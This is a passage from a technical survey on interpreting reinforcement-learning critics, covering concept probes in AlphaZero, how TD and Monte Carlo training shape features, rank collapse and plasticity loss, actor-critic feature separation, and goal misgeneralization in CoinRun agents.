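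Edits can also change an estimate for the wrong reason. In the diamond and iron tests, the state that should get the highest estimate is always the original, and its three competitors are edited. If unfamiliar combinations tended to lower the estimate, the original would score highest even if the critic had learned nothing about pickaxes. This is probably a small problem for diamonds, since the agent can come across one before it makes the right tool. It is a bigger concern for a late inventory in an early landscape. The choice of replacement tile matters too, because the researchers turned diamonds and iron into stone, which the agent can also mine. A useful control would be to make edits that shouldn't affect the estimate and measure how much they change it.

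The environment can also produce the alternative states. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) ran each of an agent's candidate actions for one step in a copy of the environment, had the critic evaluate the resulting states, and measured success over three continuations from each state. The critic ranked only 57% of 195 pairs of actions correctly, against 50% by chance. It ranked 71% correctly in the quarter of pairs with the largest gaps between estimates, and 11 of 12 when one action always succeeded and the other always failed. The median gap between estimates was 0.008, while the average gap between ripe and unripe plants in Crafter was 0.652. The tasks and agents differ, but a critic that does well on states just before a reward can rank ordinary states poorly. Small gaps can still be useful, since choosing actions by the critic's estimates raised the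 success rate from 56.9% to 70.4%.

### Human concepts in a value network

In a game like chess, the important facts are often abstract, such as whether the king is safe, and no single input entry represents them. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) looked for such concepts in AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. Its network has 20 blocks of layers followed by a policy head and a value head, which predicts the game's outcome on a scale from −1 to 1.

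"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" trained linear probes to predict each concept from the activations after each block of the network, using up to 100,000 positions from human games. The concepts included the components of the evaluation function in Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, and 116 others, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen. A penalty on the size of the weights kept the probes sparse. As controls, probes trained on the raw input showed what the network added, and probes trained to predict random numbers tested whether the probes could fit even meaningless targets.

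After 64,000 training steps, the probes explained more than 75% of the variance in Stockfish's total score from the tenth block onward. Under the criteria of Li and colleagues, this is not very surprising, because the value head has to output a similar judgment. The probe for whether the opponent threatens checkmate is more informative. Its accuracy rose throughout the network, which suggests the network looks at least one move ahead. Some concepts, such as threats, were easiest to read in early blocks, so a study of only the last layer would have missed them.

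McGrath and colleagues also learned from the probe's errors by examining the positions where its prediction of the Stockfish score was furthest off. In all 12 of these positions where the probe favoured White more than Stockfish did, White could take Black's queen, often in the middle of an exchange. AlphaZero's network has to anticipate such captures because its search can stop halfway through an exchange, whereas Stockfish searches further in these positions.

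A successful probe does not show that the value head uses a concept, and it may have found something that only correlates with the concept. Interventions are difficult because chess concepts depend on one another. For example, if a queen is pinned to its king, no edit to the position can remove the threat to the queen without also changing whether the king would be in check if the queen moved. Changing the activations instead may produce a combination that the network never encounters.

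McGrath and colleagues also studied the value output directly, by fitting it with a few concepts:

v̂ = tanh(w·c + b)

Here c is a list of concept values for a position, w holds their weights, b is a constant, and tanh maps the result to between −1 and 1. When the only concepts were the differences in the number of each piece, the weights approached the pieces' conventional values after 128,000 training steps. If a pawn had a weight of 0.1 and a queen 0.9, being a pawn ahead would give an estimate of 0.10 and being a queen ahead 0.72.

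The next regression used six Stockfish concepts, scaled so that their weights were comparable. Material mattered from about 16,000 training steps, and king safety, threats and mobility from 32,000. Control of space came late and had a low weight. Before seeing these results, Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, compared games between saved versions of AlphaZero. He thought that between 16,000 and 32,000 steps it mainly improved at judging material, and between 32,000 and 64,000 at king safety. His judgment supports the order in which the regression weights appeared.

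Such a regression resembles a split into reward components, but the concepts need not add up to the whole estimate, and a concept can predict the output without causing it. If two concepts usually occur together, the regression can shift weight from one to the other with little loss of accuracy. Sokoloski and colleagues' regression, which predicts a foraging agent's value from its fullness and the time to its next meal, has the same limitation.

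Some more recent concept probes study networks that do not estimate values. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) probes a transformer with 270 million weights that outputs move probabilities. The model plays classical chess at grandmaster level but struggles with Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting position. Its concepts can help explain its choice of move, but it has no value estimate to explain.

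### Generated counterfactual images

When the observation is an image, the state can't be altered by editing one number. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) trains a network to draw altered frames of Atari games. An encoder compresses a frame into a code, and a generator redraws the frame from that code and the agent's action probabilities. A third network is trained to predict the action probabilities from the code, while the encoder is trained to make that prediction fail. The code then has little information about the action, so the generator has to rely on the probabilities. Changing them produces a similar frame in which the agent would act differently. In one Space Invaders example, removing an enemy changes the agent's action from "move left and shoot" to "move right".

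In a user study, people without machine learning expertise identified a flawed agent more effectively with these images than with similar frames from the real game or with no explanation. But the method uses only the policy network, and Olson and colleagues left the value function to future work. *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019) comes closer to testing values, because its generator can search for states that meet a chosen target, such as those in which the agent rates every action poorly.

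Methods that generate counterfactual states remain rare. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) names GANterfactual-RL as the one successor to Olson and colleagues' method. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* found only five methods that explain actions with counterfactual states, and it shows a generated frame from the game Ms. Pac-Man in which the player's character is missing. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) reports that researchers have applied counterfactual explanations only in simple environments such as gridworlds and Atari games.

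Newer generators build on world models trained explicitly to predict the environment. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) adds a backward model that takes a different action specified by the user and generates the earlier state that would fit it. *Look Back* (2026) uses an image generator trained on Google's Dinosaur Game to show what would have happened after another action, given the same random events. It trains a policy on these frames, but they could also test a critic. Because any generator may introduce small errors, a fair test compares the critic's estimate for the altered frame with its estimate for the original frame redrawn by the same generator.

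## How learning to predict value shapes a network's features

A probe can only find information that a network's hidden layers retain after training. A critic's training signal is one number per state, so states with similar expected returns tend to have similar activations, even when the states look different. The strength of this tendency depends on the training target and on what else the network predicts from the same layers.

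### Maps of a hidden layer

Early evidence came from visualizations. The 2015 DQN paper plotted the last hidden layer's activations for Space Invaders using t-SNE, which maps data to two dimensions while trying to keep close neighbours together. Screens that looked alike mostly landed near each other, but so did some that looked different and had similar value estimates. Near the end of a level, for example, the condition of the player's bunkers had little effect on where a screen landed, which the researchers attributed to the bunkers no longer mattering much.

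A 2016 study by Zahavy and colleagues interpreted such t-SNE maps in more detail, using features they defined by hand for each game. In *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games*, Zhang and colleagues (2024) criticize this early work because Atari scenes are fixed, so a map can't show whether the network groups states by meaning or by similar pixels. They also object that the t-SNE layout changes with the random seed and the number of states.

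Zhang and colleagues used four games with randomly generated levels, including CoinRun. They trained PPO agents with an extra module that compresses each state's activations to a point on a plane, roughly preserving relative distances, and assigns the point to the nearest of eight centres. In Ninja, where the agent jumps between ledges to reach a mushroom, the eight groups matched behaviours such as a high jump or the final approach. In one episode, the agent walked back and forth beside the right-hand wall with no mushroom in sight, and its states stayed in the final-approach group. The researchers concluded that the wall triggered the behaviour, not the mushroom. Fifteen people watched clips sorted by group and gave statements such as "the clips of each cluster consistently display the same skill" average ratings between 4.1 and 4.5 out of 5.

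Zhang and colleagues conclude that deep reinforcement learning groups states by meaning on its own, but their evidence doesn't establish this. Ordinary PPO's t-SNE map of about 25,000 CoinRun states showed no clear clusters, and the added module's loss encourages dense ones. The raters also saw no alternative grouping for comparison. The study better supports a practical claim, that a designer can get readable groups at little cost in score. The groups probably reflect the policy as much as the value estimate, because both read from the same trunk. (A later section compares the features of separate actors and critics.)

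### Why a value target groups states

The mathematics is simplest for the last hidden layer. Let φ(s) be its activations in state s and w the weights of the value output, so that

V(s) = φ(s)·w

Suppose for now that w is fixed and that each state's activations can change independently of the others. A training step with step size α then changes them by

φ(s) ← φ(s) + αδw

where δ is the target minus the current estimate. Every state moves along the same direction, w, until its estimate matches its target. The part of φ(s) at right angles to w never changes.

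With w = (1, 0), two states that start at (0.2, 0.5) and (0.1, −0.7) and have a target of 0.81 end at (0.81, 0.5) and (0.81, −0.7). Their estimates are equal, but they are still 1.2 apart. If the activations start out small, or training penalizes their size, the second number is close to 0 for both and the states nearly coincide. Without any right-angle part, the distance between two states is exactly the difference between their estimates divided by the length of w. In general, it can't be smaller than that:

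‖φ(s) − φ(s′)‖ ≥ |V(s) − V(s′)| / ‖w‖

A value target guarantees that states with different estimates have different features, but it only allows states with the same estimate, such as the five with a value of 0.81, to have the same features. If a probe of the critic can't distinguish a guaranteed reward from a gamble, an agent with a separate actor may still do so, because the actor has its own features.

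A difference between two states' features at right angles to the output weight vector w doesn't affect the value estimate, and may be left over from the random starting weights. Before interpreting the distance between two states, it helps to split the difference into the part along w and the rest. A t-SNE map doesn't separate these parts. A critic with several outputs, such as one per reward component, has a weight vector for each, and its features have to preserve any distinction that changes one of the outputs.

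### What TD learning adds to the features

The calculation above treats the targets as fixed, but TD targets change with the value estimates for the next states, so the transitions between states also shape the features.

Suppose an agent wanders between a hall and a room. From the hall, it enters the room half the time and otherwise stays. From the room, it goes to the hall 10% of the time and otherwise stays. The transition matrix P has rows (0.5, 0.5) and (0.1, 0.9). Multiplying by P only rescales its eigenvectors, (1, 1) and (5, −1), by factors (eigenvalues) of 1 and 0.4 respectively.

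*On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics* (Lyle and Rowland, 2021) shows that when value estimates are stored in a table, TD learning removes the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ at the rate 1 − γλ. With γ = 0.9, the rates are 0.1 for (1, 1) and 0.64 for (5, −1). Suppose there are no rewards, so both true values are 0, and the estimates start at 1 for the hall and 0 for the room. After 100 updates of both states with a step size of 0.1, the estimates are 0.062 and 0.061. They become almost equal before reaching 0 because the two states lead to each other. Monte Carlo training removes all errors at the same rate, so the room's estimate stays at 0 while the hall's falls to 0.00003. Unlike Monte Carlo estimates, TD estimates thus reflect the transitions between states even without rewards.

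This doesn't automatically carry over to learned features. Each feature update is a multiple of w, so if rewards are rare and the network learns to output 0 by shrinking w, the features stop changing. Lyle and Rowland prove that learned features do line up with the leading eigenvectors when the network makes very many value predictions from the same features, using fixed random output weights. Without rewards, though, the features also shrink toward zero. Predicting the values of many random reward functions prevents this. As expected, Double DQN with this extra task generally did well in Atari games with rare rewards, notably Montezuma's Revenge, but was unstable in Seaquest.

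In a small gridworld with four rooms, Lyle and Rowland let the output weights change along with the features. One feature first resembled a smooth eigenvector and later a jagged one with the most negative eigenvalue. The theory for fixed output weights therefore describes only part of how features change.

Le Lan, Tu and colleagues (2023), in *Bootstrapped Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse the case in which the output weights adapt fully at every moment. The network has d features and predicts the discounted visits to every state, as in the successor representation. Their results for the two training methods differ:

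- TD features tend toward the d eigenvectors of P with the largest eigenvalues. More precisely, they tend toward the space of patterns that these eigenvectors span.
- Monte Carlo features span the d leading left singular vectors of (I − γP)⁻¹, the table of discounted visits. These are the patterns that best reconstruct the table under a squared-error loss.

With a single feature for the hall and the room, TD learning tends toward (1, 1) and Monte Carlo regression gives (0.87, 1). If every step in the room earns a reward of 1, the true values are 7.03 for the hall and 8.59 for the room, a ratio of 0.82. The TD feature makes the two estimates equal, while the Monte Carlo feature gives them a ratio of 0.87, which is closer to the true one.

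The two kinds of features are the same if P is symmetric, meaning that a move from one state to another is as likely as the reverse. Most games aren't symmetric, since an agent can walk into lava but not back out. In simulations with 30 random environments of 50 states, the two methods learned different features, as the theory predicts.

TD features may also never converge. Le Lan and colleagues give an example with three states in a loop (1 → 2 → 3 → 1) and two features, where the space the features span keeps rotating during training. Every rotated version is equally good for learning the value function by TD, so the critic can keep working while its units keep changing what they respond to. An interpretation of a single unit may be out of date a few thousand updates later.

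These results assume that updating one state's features doesn't change the features of any other state, which isn't true of a neural network. The theorem also shows only that TD learning moves away from the other sets of eigenvectors, not that it always reaches the leading ones. It is best treated as predicting that a TD critic will tend to give states that lead to one another more similar features than their values require.

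### One value function or all of them

A critic's features are trained to represent one value function and may represent others poorly. *A Geometric Perspective on Optimal Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) makes this precise by treating a value function as a point in a space with one coordinate per state. The points for all possible policies form a polytope, a shape with flat sides. If a critic has d features and a linear output, its possible estimates form a flat d-dimensional slice through the origin. The best approximation to a value function is the nearest point on that slice.

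With two states and one feature, the slice is a line. A line through (7.03, 8.59) represents the values of the wandering agent exactly. If the agent instead always heads for the hall and stays there, the true values are 0 for the hall and 1 for the room, and the nearest point on the line is (0.49, 0.60). The same feature then misses most of the difference between the two states.

Bellemare and colleagues therefore score a set of features by its worst error over all policies. They prove that this error occurs at a corner of the polytope's convex hull, so only the corners need checking. Each corner is the value function of a policy that maximizes the return from some states and minimizes it from others. With n states there are at most 2ⁿ of these "adversarial value functions", which is too many to check in a large environment.

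Their experiment used a gridworld with four rooms and 104 states. They trained 16 features to predict one of three targets:

- the value function of a policy that moves at random;
- the value functions of 1,000 fixed policies with randomly chosen actions;
- 1,000 adversarial value functions.

The features trained on one value function looked like that function or its negative, and captured little beyond the rough distance to the goal. The features trained on random policies were worse, because almost all of these policies avoid the goal. The adversarial targets produced features that picked out rooms, parts of rooms and paths between distant places.

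The researchers then froze the features and trained a new agent on top of them to reach the goal. The agent failed with features from the single value function, even when it had more of them. These features pointed in many independent directions, so they were not redundant, but the extra directions did not help represent other value functions. This fits the calculation for the last layer, where no target has shaped the right-angle directions.

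The critic of an improving agent is somewhere in between, because it has to fit a succession of policies. Its features may still contain distinctions that mattered under an earlier policy but no longer affect the value.

### Falling rank

Training can also reduce the number of directions along which a critic's activations vary. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) measured this with the effective rank in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They stacked the last hidden layer's activations for a batch of states and actions into a matrix and computed its singular values, which measure how strongly the activations vary along each of several independent directions. The effective rank is the number of singular values, counted from the largest, needed to reach 99% of their sum. For example, singular values of 60, 30, 9.5 and 0.5 give an effective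 rank of 3, while four equal values give 4.

For agents trained on recorded Atari games, the effective rank rose at first and then dropped steeply, leaving only 20 to 100 of the 512 possible directions active. Four times as much data did not prevent the drop, and more gradient updates per step of new experience made it worse. Scores usually fell along with the rank.

Several controls pointed to bootstrapping as the cause. In a gridworld, the rank still fell when the researchers restarted the network from random weights before each round of fitting, so a bad starting point was not the cause. It also fell when the policy stayed fixed, but it did not collapse when the targets were Monte Carlo returns. Kumar and colleagues explain this with simplified models of a network, in which gradient descent strengthens large singular values much faster than small ones. Ordinary regression fits a fixed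 target, but with bootstrapping each round fits targets computed from the previous round's output, so the loss of rank can compound.

A low rank should matter because it limits which later targets the network can fit. In the gridworld, where Kumar and colleagues could compute the optimal action values, a linear readout of the features fitted those values worse and worse as training went on. The researchers then added a penalty that increases the effective rank by shrinking the largest singular value and raising the smallest.

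| Agent | Data | Median change in score with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | Recorded games | +74.5% (better in 16 of 16 games) |
| CQL, a cautious method for recorded data | Recorded games | +14.1% (better in 11 of 16 games) |
| Rainbow, an improved DQN | Its own play | +20.6% |
| DQN | Its own play | −11.5% |

The last row shows that a higher rank doesn't guarantee better play, and Kumar and colleagues say that the penalty treats a symptom. In 2022, Gulcehre and colleagues tested the link between rank and performance on three sets of recorded data. They found a direct association only in restricted settings, and it disappeared when they varied the training settings more widely. They also concluded that bootstrapping alone could not explain the collapse.

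When an agent collects its own data, cause and effect can run the other way. An agent that plays badly may see only the opening screens, and activations for a few similar screens will have a low rank whatever state the network is in. Some loss of rank is also harmless or even useful, since a good critic should ignore irrelevant details. The effective rank is therefore a warning sign at most. For an interpreter it has a more direct use, because it estimates how many directions are worth examining. (A later section covers rank measurements in the critics of language models.)

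### Lost capacity and inactive units

Rank describes a network's current features, not its ability to learn new ones. In 2022, Lyle, Rowland and Dabney measured that ability by testing how well networks from different points in training could fit new targets. Networks that had trained on a long sequence of changing targets adapted more slowly, an effect the researchers called capacity loss. It was most harmful in games with rare rewards. To counter it, they kept some outputs of the features close to their values at the start of training, which greatly improved play in Montezuma's Revenge.

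In 2023, Sokar and colleagues divided each unit's average absolute activation by the average for its layer and called the unit dormant if the result was at or below a small threshold. If four units have average activations of 1, 1, 2 and 0, the layer's average is 1 and the last unit is dormant. The share of dormant units grew during training in several algorithms and environments. Performance improved when the researchers periodically gave these units new incoming weights and set their outgoing weights to zero, which left the network's output nearly unchanged. This is better evidence that dormant units hurt performance than a correlation between dormant units and scores, although new weights may also help for other reasons.

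Researchers now usually discuss these problems together as loss of plasticity, meaning that the network becomes less able to keep learning. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) presents a theory that attributes this loss to two mechanisms, along with a remedy, Sample Weight Decay, that can be added to various algorithms.

Much of the recent progress has come from architecture. Layer normalization rescales a layer's activations for each input to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which keeps them from growing without limit. SimbaV2 and BRC, the two 2025 agents mentioned earlier for their categorical targets, combine normalization with larger critics, and the added size helped in both cases. Palenicek and colleagues' XQC agent also normalizes activations and weights.

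Normalization changes how to interpret distances between activations. Suppose φ(s) and w always have length 1. If a state's value estimate is 0.6, the part of φ(s) perpendicular to w must have length 0.8, since 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. Two states with this estimate can have identical activations or activations as much as 1.6 apart. Because the perpendicular part can no longer be zero, a large distance between two states is even weaker evidence that the critic values them differently.

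Combining remedies for plasticity loss, a network's declining ability to learn, does not always help. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) trained SAC agents on three simulated control tasks with controlled amounts of noise in the observations and actions. Methods that preserve plasticity helped in the two harder tasks, and helped more as the observations became noisier. But resets (restarting parts of the network during training) worked better alone than with layer normalization at every level of observation noise. Noise accelerated plasticity loss in harder tasks and sometimes prevented it in easier ones. Plasticity loss was greatest early in training, but in the hardest settings the main cause of failure was unstable TD learning. A critic's poor features may therefore result from plasticity loss or from training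 on bad targets.

### Stages of training that behaviour does not show

A network's internal organization can also keep changing after its behaviour has settled. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*, studied this in an agent trained by REINFORCE with no critic or baseline, so only measured returns shaped its features.

The agent is a mouse that looks for cheese on an 11 × 11 grid. In 40% of the training episodes the cheese is in the top-left corner, and in the rest it can be anywhere. Training goes through three phases:

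| Phase | Behaviour | Typical spread of susceptibilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left at random, wherever the cheese is | 0.0004 |
| 2 | Heads for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it is on the way | 0.003 |
| 3, start | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 0.012 |
| 3, end | The same | 0.002 |

A susceptibility measures how one layer responds when a particular starting state s becomes slightly more common. The calculation samples many sets of weights close to the trained ones and computes their regret, which is the best possible expected return minus the policy's expected return. For layer C, the susceptibility is

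χ = Cov(O_C, G − G_s)

where O_C is the increase in regret when only the weights of layer C vary, G is the regret for the usual starting states, and G_s is the regret if every episode starts in s. A positive number means that more episodes from s would make the layer effectively more complex.

In phase 1 the policy ignored the cheese, but the susceptibilities already distinguished starting states where the mouse could reach it by luck from those where it could not. They also highlighted a small set of states with the cheese next to the corner. When Elliott and colleagues removed these states from training, the share of runs that reached phase 3 fell from 91% to 67%. When they removed a mirror-image set instead, the share was 89%. The susceptibilities had therefore identified states that mattered to later learning before those states affected the policy.

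At the start of phase 3, the agent behaved equally well in all directions, but the susceptibilities formed two clusters. One cluster contained starting positions below or to the right of the cheese, which the phase 2 policy could already solve. The clusters then gradually merged while the policy stayed almost the same. Elliott and colleagues interpret this as two internal methods becoming one simpler method.

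To check whether the clusters were real, the researchers also trained agents with the cheese placed at random in every episode. Most of these agents still treated one or two compass directions differently, and the favoured directions varied with the initial weights. The researchers then mirrored the cheese to the other side of the mouse and measured how the activations changed. They added multiples of this change to the original activations to find the smallest multiple that changed the agent's move. In the last hidden layer, moves in the favoured directions were harder to disrupt in 76% of 79 runs.

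By the end of training, the susceptibilities identified favoured directions in only 2 of 97 runs, compared with 80 of 101 earlier. But the directions favoured early on were still harder to disrupt. The susceptibilities no longer reflected a difference that still affected how the network responded, so the merging clusters don't prove that the two methods had become one.

The method takes a lot of computation, and its theory requires optimal policies to get the maximum reward every time, which rules out most environments with random outcomes. The grid has only 14,520 states, so the researchers could compute regret exactly. For larger tasks, they suggest substituting a learned value function, which takes less computation, but its errors would affect the measurement.

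## Why policy and value outputs use different features

When an agent has a critic, its policy and value estimate often depend on different information. A single screen can make the right action obvious while giving little indication of how much reward lies ahead.

### One action, two values

Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, give an example from Ninja, a game with randomly generated levels in the Procgen benchmark. Two Ninja levels open with the same arrangement of agent, bombs and platform, but one has a black background and the other a blue one. Moving right is the best action in both. A PPO agent finishes the black level in 24 steps and the blue one in 50. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 10, so with a discount of 0.999, a common setting for these games, the opening screens have values of 10 × 0.999²⁴ ≈ 9.76 and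 10 × 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 9.51.

The agent sees only part of a level at a time, and nothing relevant to the task on the opening screen shows how long the level is. To output the correct values for two levels of different lengths, a critic must therefore recognize the individual levels, perhaps by their backgrounds. Features that identify familiar levels don't help on a new one. They do little harm in a separate critic, but in a shared trunk the policy head reads the same features and can come to depend on them.

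A PPO agent trained on 200 levels estimated a higher value for the black level's opening screen. Its estimates also rose almost linearly over an episode, as if they depended on the number of steps left, much like those of the CoinRun agents trained on few levels. An agent trained on 10,000 levels showed no such trend.

Raileanu and Fergus also trained PPO agents on sets of six different sizes, between 200 and 10,000 levels. Agents trained on more levels scored better on unseen levels but had a higher value loss. This fits the argument but doesn't prove it. Even if the value head had no effect on the policy, a larger set of levels could raise the value loss because it is harder to memorize, and could raise the score because it gives the policy more varied practice.

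### Phased training and separate networks

In *Phasic Policy Gradient*, Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues (2020) found that sharing features between the actor and critic was critical in Procgen, although separate networks are the obvious remedy. According to Raileanu and Fergus, agents with fully separate networks made no visible progress on many of the games in those experiments. They attribute this to the policy's sparse and noisy gradients, and say an actor that learns from images needs a denser signal to develop useful features.

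Phasic Policy Gradient (PPG) supplies that signal at intervals. Most of the time, in the policy phase, PPO trains an actor and a separate critic. After a number of policy updates (32 in the setup of Garcin and colleagues), an auxiliary phase trains a second head on the actor's network to predict value, with the loss

L = ½(V_aux(s) − target)² + β · KL(π_old, π)

The KL term measures how far the action probabilities have moved from those at the start of the phase, and β sets how strongly the loss penalizes that change. The actor's hidden layers therefore learn features that predict value while the policy stays nearly the same. The extra head serves only to train these features, because the separate critic still computes the advantages.

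PPG learned faster than PPO in nearly every Procgen game. The policy and value outputs also worked best with different amounts of training on the same data. One pass over each batch was close to optimal for the policy, while extra passes in the auxiliary phase helped up to about six. With PPO, three passes for both worked best. Cobbe and colleagues also tested a single network that stops the value gradient from reaching the shared layers during the policy phase. It did almost as well as the version with two networks, so the timing of the value loss's effect on the policy's features seems to matter more than whether the networks are separate.

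Raileanu and Fergus never use the value loss to train the actor. In their algorithm, DAAC, the actor has an extra head that predicts the advantage of the action taken, and a separate critic supplies the advantage estimates. In the Ninja example, suppose the agent wastes one step, then continues as usual. This lowers the value by 0.1%, or 0.0098 in the black level and 0.0095 in the blue one. The advantages of the wasted step therefore differ by about 0.00025, while the values differ by 0.25. The argument is weaker for fatal mistakes, because an agent that runs into a bomb loses the entire value, so the advantage differs between the levels as much as the value does. Raileanu and Fergus acknowledge that they have no firm theoretical argument for why predicting advantages helps.

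IDAAC adds another restriction. A small network, the discriminator, receives the actor's features for two observations from the same episode and learns to tell which came first. The actor's hidden layers are trained to make the discriminator fail, which discourages features that track how much of the level is left. The table shows average Procgen scores after training on 200 levels, with PPO's score set to 100 in each column.

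| Agent | Training levels | Unseen levels |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100 | 100 |
| PPG | 144.5 | 152.2 |
| DAAC | 131.0 | 162.3 |
| IDAAC | 132.2 | 163.7 |

PPG did best on the training levels, while DAAC and IDAAC did best on unseen ones. We would expect this if value features help an actor learn but also make it overfit to the levels it has seen. The gap between DAAC and IDAAC is much smaller than the variation between runs (about 6 points), so the discriminator's benefit on Procgen is doubtful. The best evidence for the asymmetry comes from two variants of DAAC that Raileanu and Fergus tested on four games. One kept the separate critic but had the actor predict value instead of advantage, and the other predicted value and advantage from a single network. Both variants did worse than DAAC on unseen levels.

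Researchers still use this design. *Reinforcement learning to choose optimizers* (2026) uses DAAC to train a policy that picks the algorithm for updating another network's weights, because the policy has to work on new tasks.

### What the two networks' features contain

Garcin and colleagues argue that the best features for an actor and for a critic are different in kind, a stronger claim than that the two losses interfere with each other. Their example is an assembly line where an agent inspects parts one at a time and accepts or rejects each one. The agent gets a higher reward for a correct decision than for a mistake, and accepting a defective part ends the episode.

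Suppose an agent accepts or rejects parts, half of which are defective. Each correct decision earns a reward of 1, each mistake earns 0, and there is no discount. The actor needs only to detect whether the current part is defective. An agent that always decides correctly and has three parts left has a value of 3 whether or not the current part is defective, so its critic needs only the number of parts left. An agent given only this number could do no better than reject every part, which gives an average return of 1.5 instead of 3.

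A shared trunk could represent both facts. The two sets of features are incompatible only when each is as compact as possible, and Garcin and colleagues expect this incompatibility to matter when a network has limited capacity. But network size alone doesn't explain the benefit of separation, since their separate networks outperformed a shared network with four times as many weights.

To measure what real networks represent, researchers trained PPO agents on 200 levels of each Procgen game and estimated four mutual information values from 4,096 steps at the end of training. Mutual information is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and it is zero if the two are independent. Z stands for the features at one step and Z′ for those at the next. The table compares the ideal features for the assembly line with the measured change when the actor and critic have separate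 trunks.

| Information in the features about | Ideal actor | Measured actor | Ideal critic | Measured critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which training level this is, I(Z;L) | None | −20% | Some | +35% |
| The return from this step, I(Z;V) | None | +37% | Maximal | +41% |
| The action taken between two steps, I((Z,Z′);A) | Maximal | +23% | None | −48% |
| The features at the next step, I(Z;Z′) | None | −96% | Maximal | +324% |

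The ideal columns follow from the example. The condition of one part doesn't predict the condition of the next, so the actor's consecutive features are unrelated. The number of parts left falls by one after every correct decision, so the critic's consecutive features predict each other perfectly but contain no information about the action. Long lines occur only in some levels, so the critic's features contain some information about the level.

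In seven of the eight measured cells, the change goes in the direction the example suggests. The exception is value information in the actor, which rose by 37% even though the actor in the example doesn't need it. So a separate policy network does not ignore value. Garcin and colleagues also calculated what share of the information in the observations the features retain. The separate actor kept 90.1% of the information about value, almost as much as the critic's 93.7%. The gap was much larger for information about the level, of which the actor kept 52.3% and the critic 88.4%.

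Features computed from an image can't contain more information than the image itself, but some of the estimates behind these figures implied that they did, so the researchers capped the shares at 100%. The percentages in the table are specific to PPO. With PPG, separation slightly increased the actor's share of level information, from 70.0% to 75.5%.

Level information matters because it limits how well an actor is guaranteed to generalize. Garcin and colleagues prove that the gap between the return on training levels and on all levels is at most

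√( (2D²/|L|) × I(Z;L) )

where Z are the actor's features, |L| is the number of training levels and D is twice the largest possible absolute value. Reducing I(Z;L) by 20% lowers this bound by about 11%.

The same reasoning helps explain why PPG does well although it trains the actor's features to predict value. Some value information, such as the number of parts visible on the line, holds in every level, while some, such as a blue background that means 50 steps, holds only in particular levels. PPG's auxiliary phase combines many batches. Garcin and colleagues found that the actor's value information and its score rose only when these batches together were large and varied, whereas extra training steps mainly added information about the level. They suggest that an actor benefits from learning almost anything that holds across levels, and that whether it concerns value matters less.

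In these experiments, PPO with fully separate networks and no auxiliary signal did better than shared PPO on both training and unseen levels, which conflicts with the earlier work. Separation may have worked because the actor made one pass over each batch and the critic made nine.

### How a critic affects what the actor sees

The actor's value information rises even though a separate actor receives no gradient from the value loss and is connected to the critic only through the advantage estimate. Either the actor becomes better at extracting value information, or the agent starts visiting states whose observations contain more of it.

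The evidence favours different observations as the explanation. The shared trunk kept 89.3% of the available value information and the separate actor kept 90.1%, which is not a significant difference. But agents with separate networks collected observations that contained more information about value. Garcin and colleagues then gave only the critic an extra training objective, MICo, which makes distances between features reflect differences in value. In most cases this also increased the value information in the observations. When they instead trained the critic to predict the environment's dynamics, the information about actions increased. Information about the level didn't change much, since the policy has no control over which level it plays.

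A critic therefore influences exploration. Garcin and colleagues describe it as biasing the policy toward data that suit the critic's objective, but they don't explain step by step how this happens. Errors in the value estimates are one plausible cause, since PPO favours actions that lead to overestimated states until training corrects the estimates. The critic's features affect how it generalizes, and therefore which states it overestimates.

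The bias usually lowered scores. Adding MICo to the critic made PPO worse and adding advantage prediction to the actor made no difference, but using both improved scores sharply. The researchers think some actor objectives may cancel the bias from the critic. An actor's behaviour can reflect its critic even if the two networks share no features, because the critic helped determine the data the actor trained on.

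### Two different proxies in CoinRun

Information measures can show that an actor and a critic differ, but not whether the difference affects what the agent pursues. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) tested this with PPO agents in CoinRun in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but acts as if it had a different goal from the one its reward specified. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. In the test levels, the coin was placed at random, and the agent generally ran past it to the end.

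Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) measured how little the coin influenced a similar agent in *CoinRun*. Over 50,000 levels where the coin had been moved, their agent collected it 59.13% of the time, mostly because it was on the agent's path. A program that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down-right collected it 55.50% of the time. The small difference may come only from the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the coin was visible behind the agent, which kept jumping against the end wall.

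Langosco and colleagues examined the critic in the same situation, averaging its value estimates over 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. In training, a state beside the end wall was always close to the reward, so the wall predicted the reward as well as the coin did.

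They then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just left of the wall and fell once the agent had passed through it. An actor seeking the states that the critic rated highest would have stopped at the wall or turned back, but this one kept moving right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the critic had learned the proxy "reach the wall" and the actor the proxy "move right", even though both were heads on a shared trunk.

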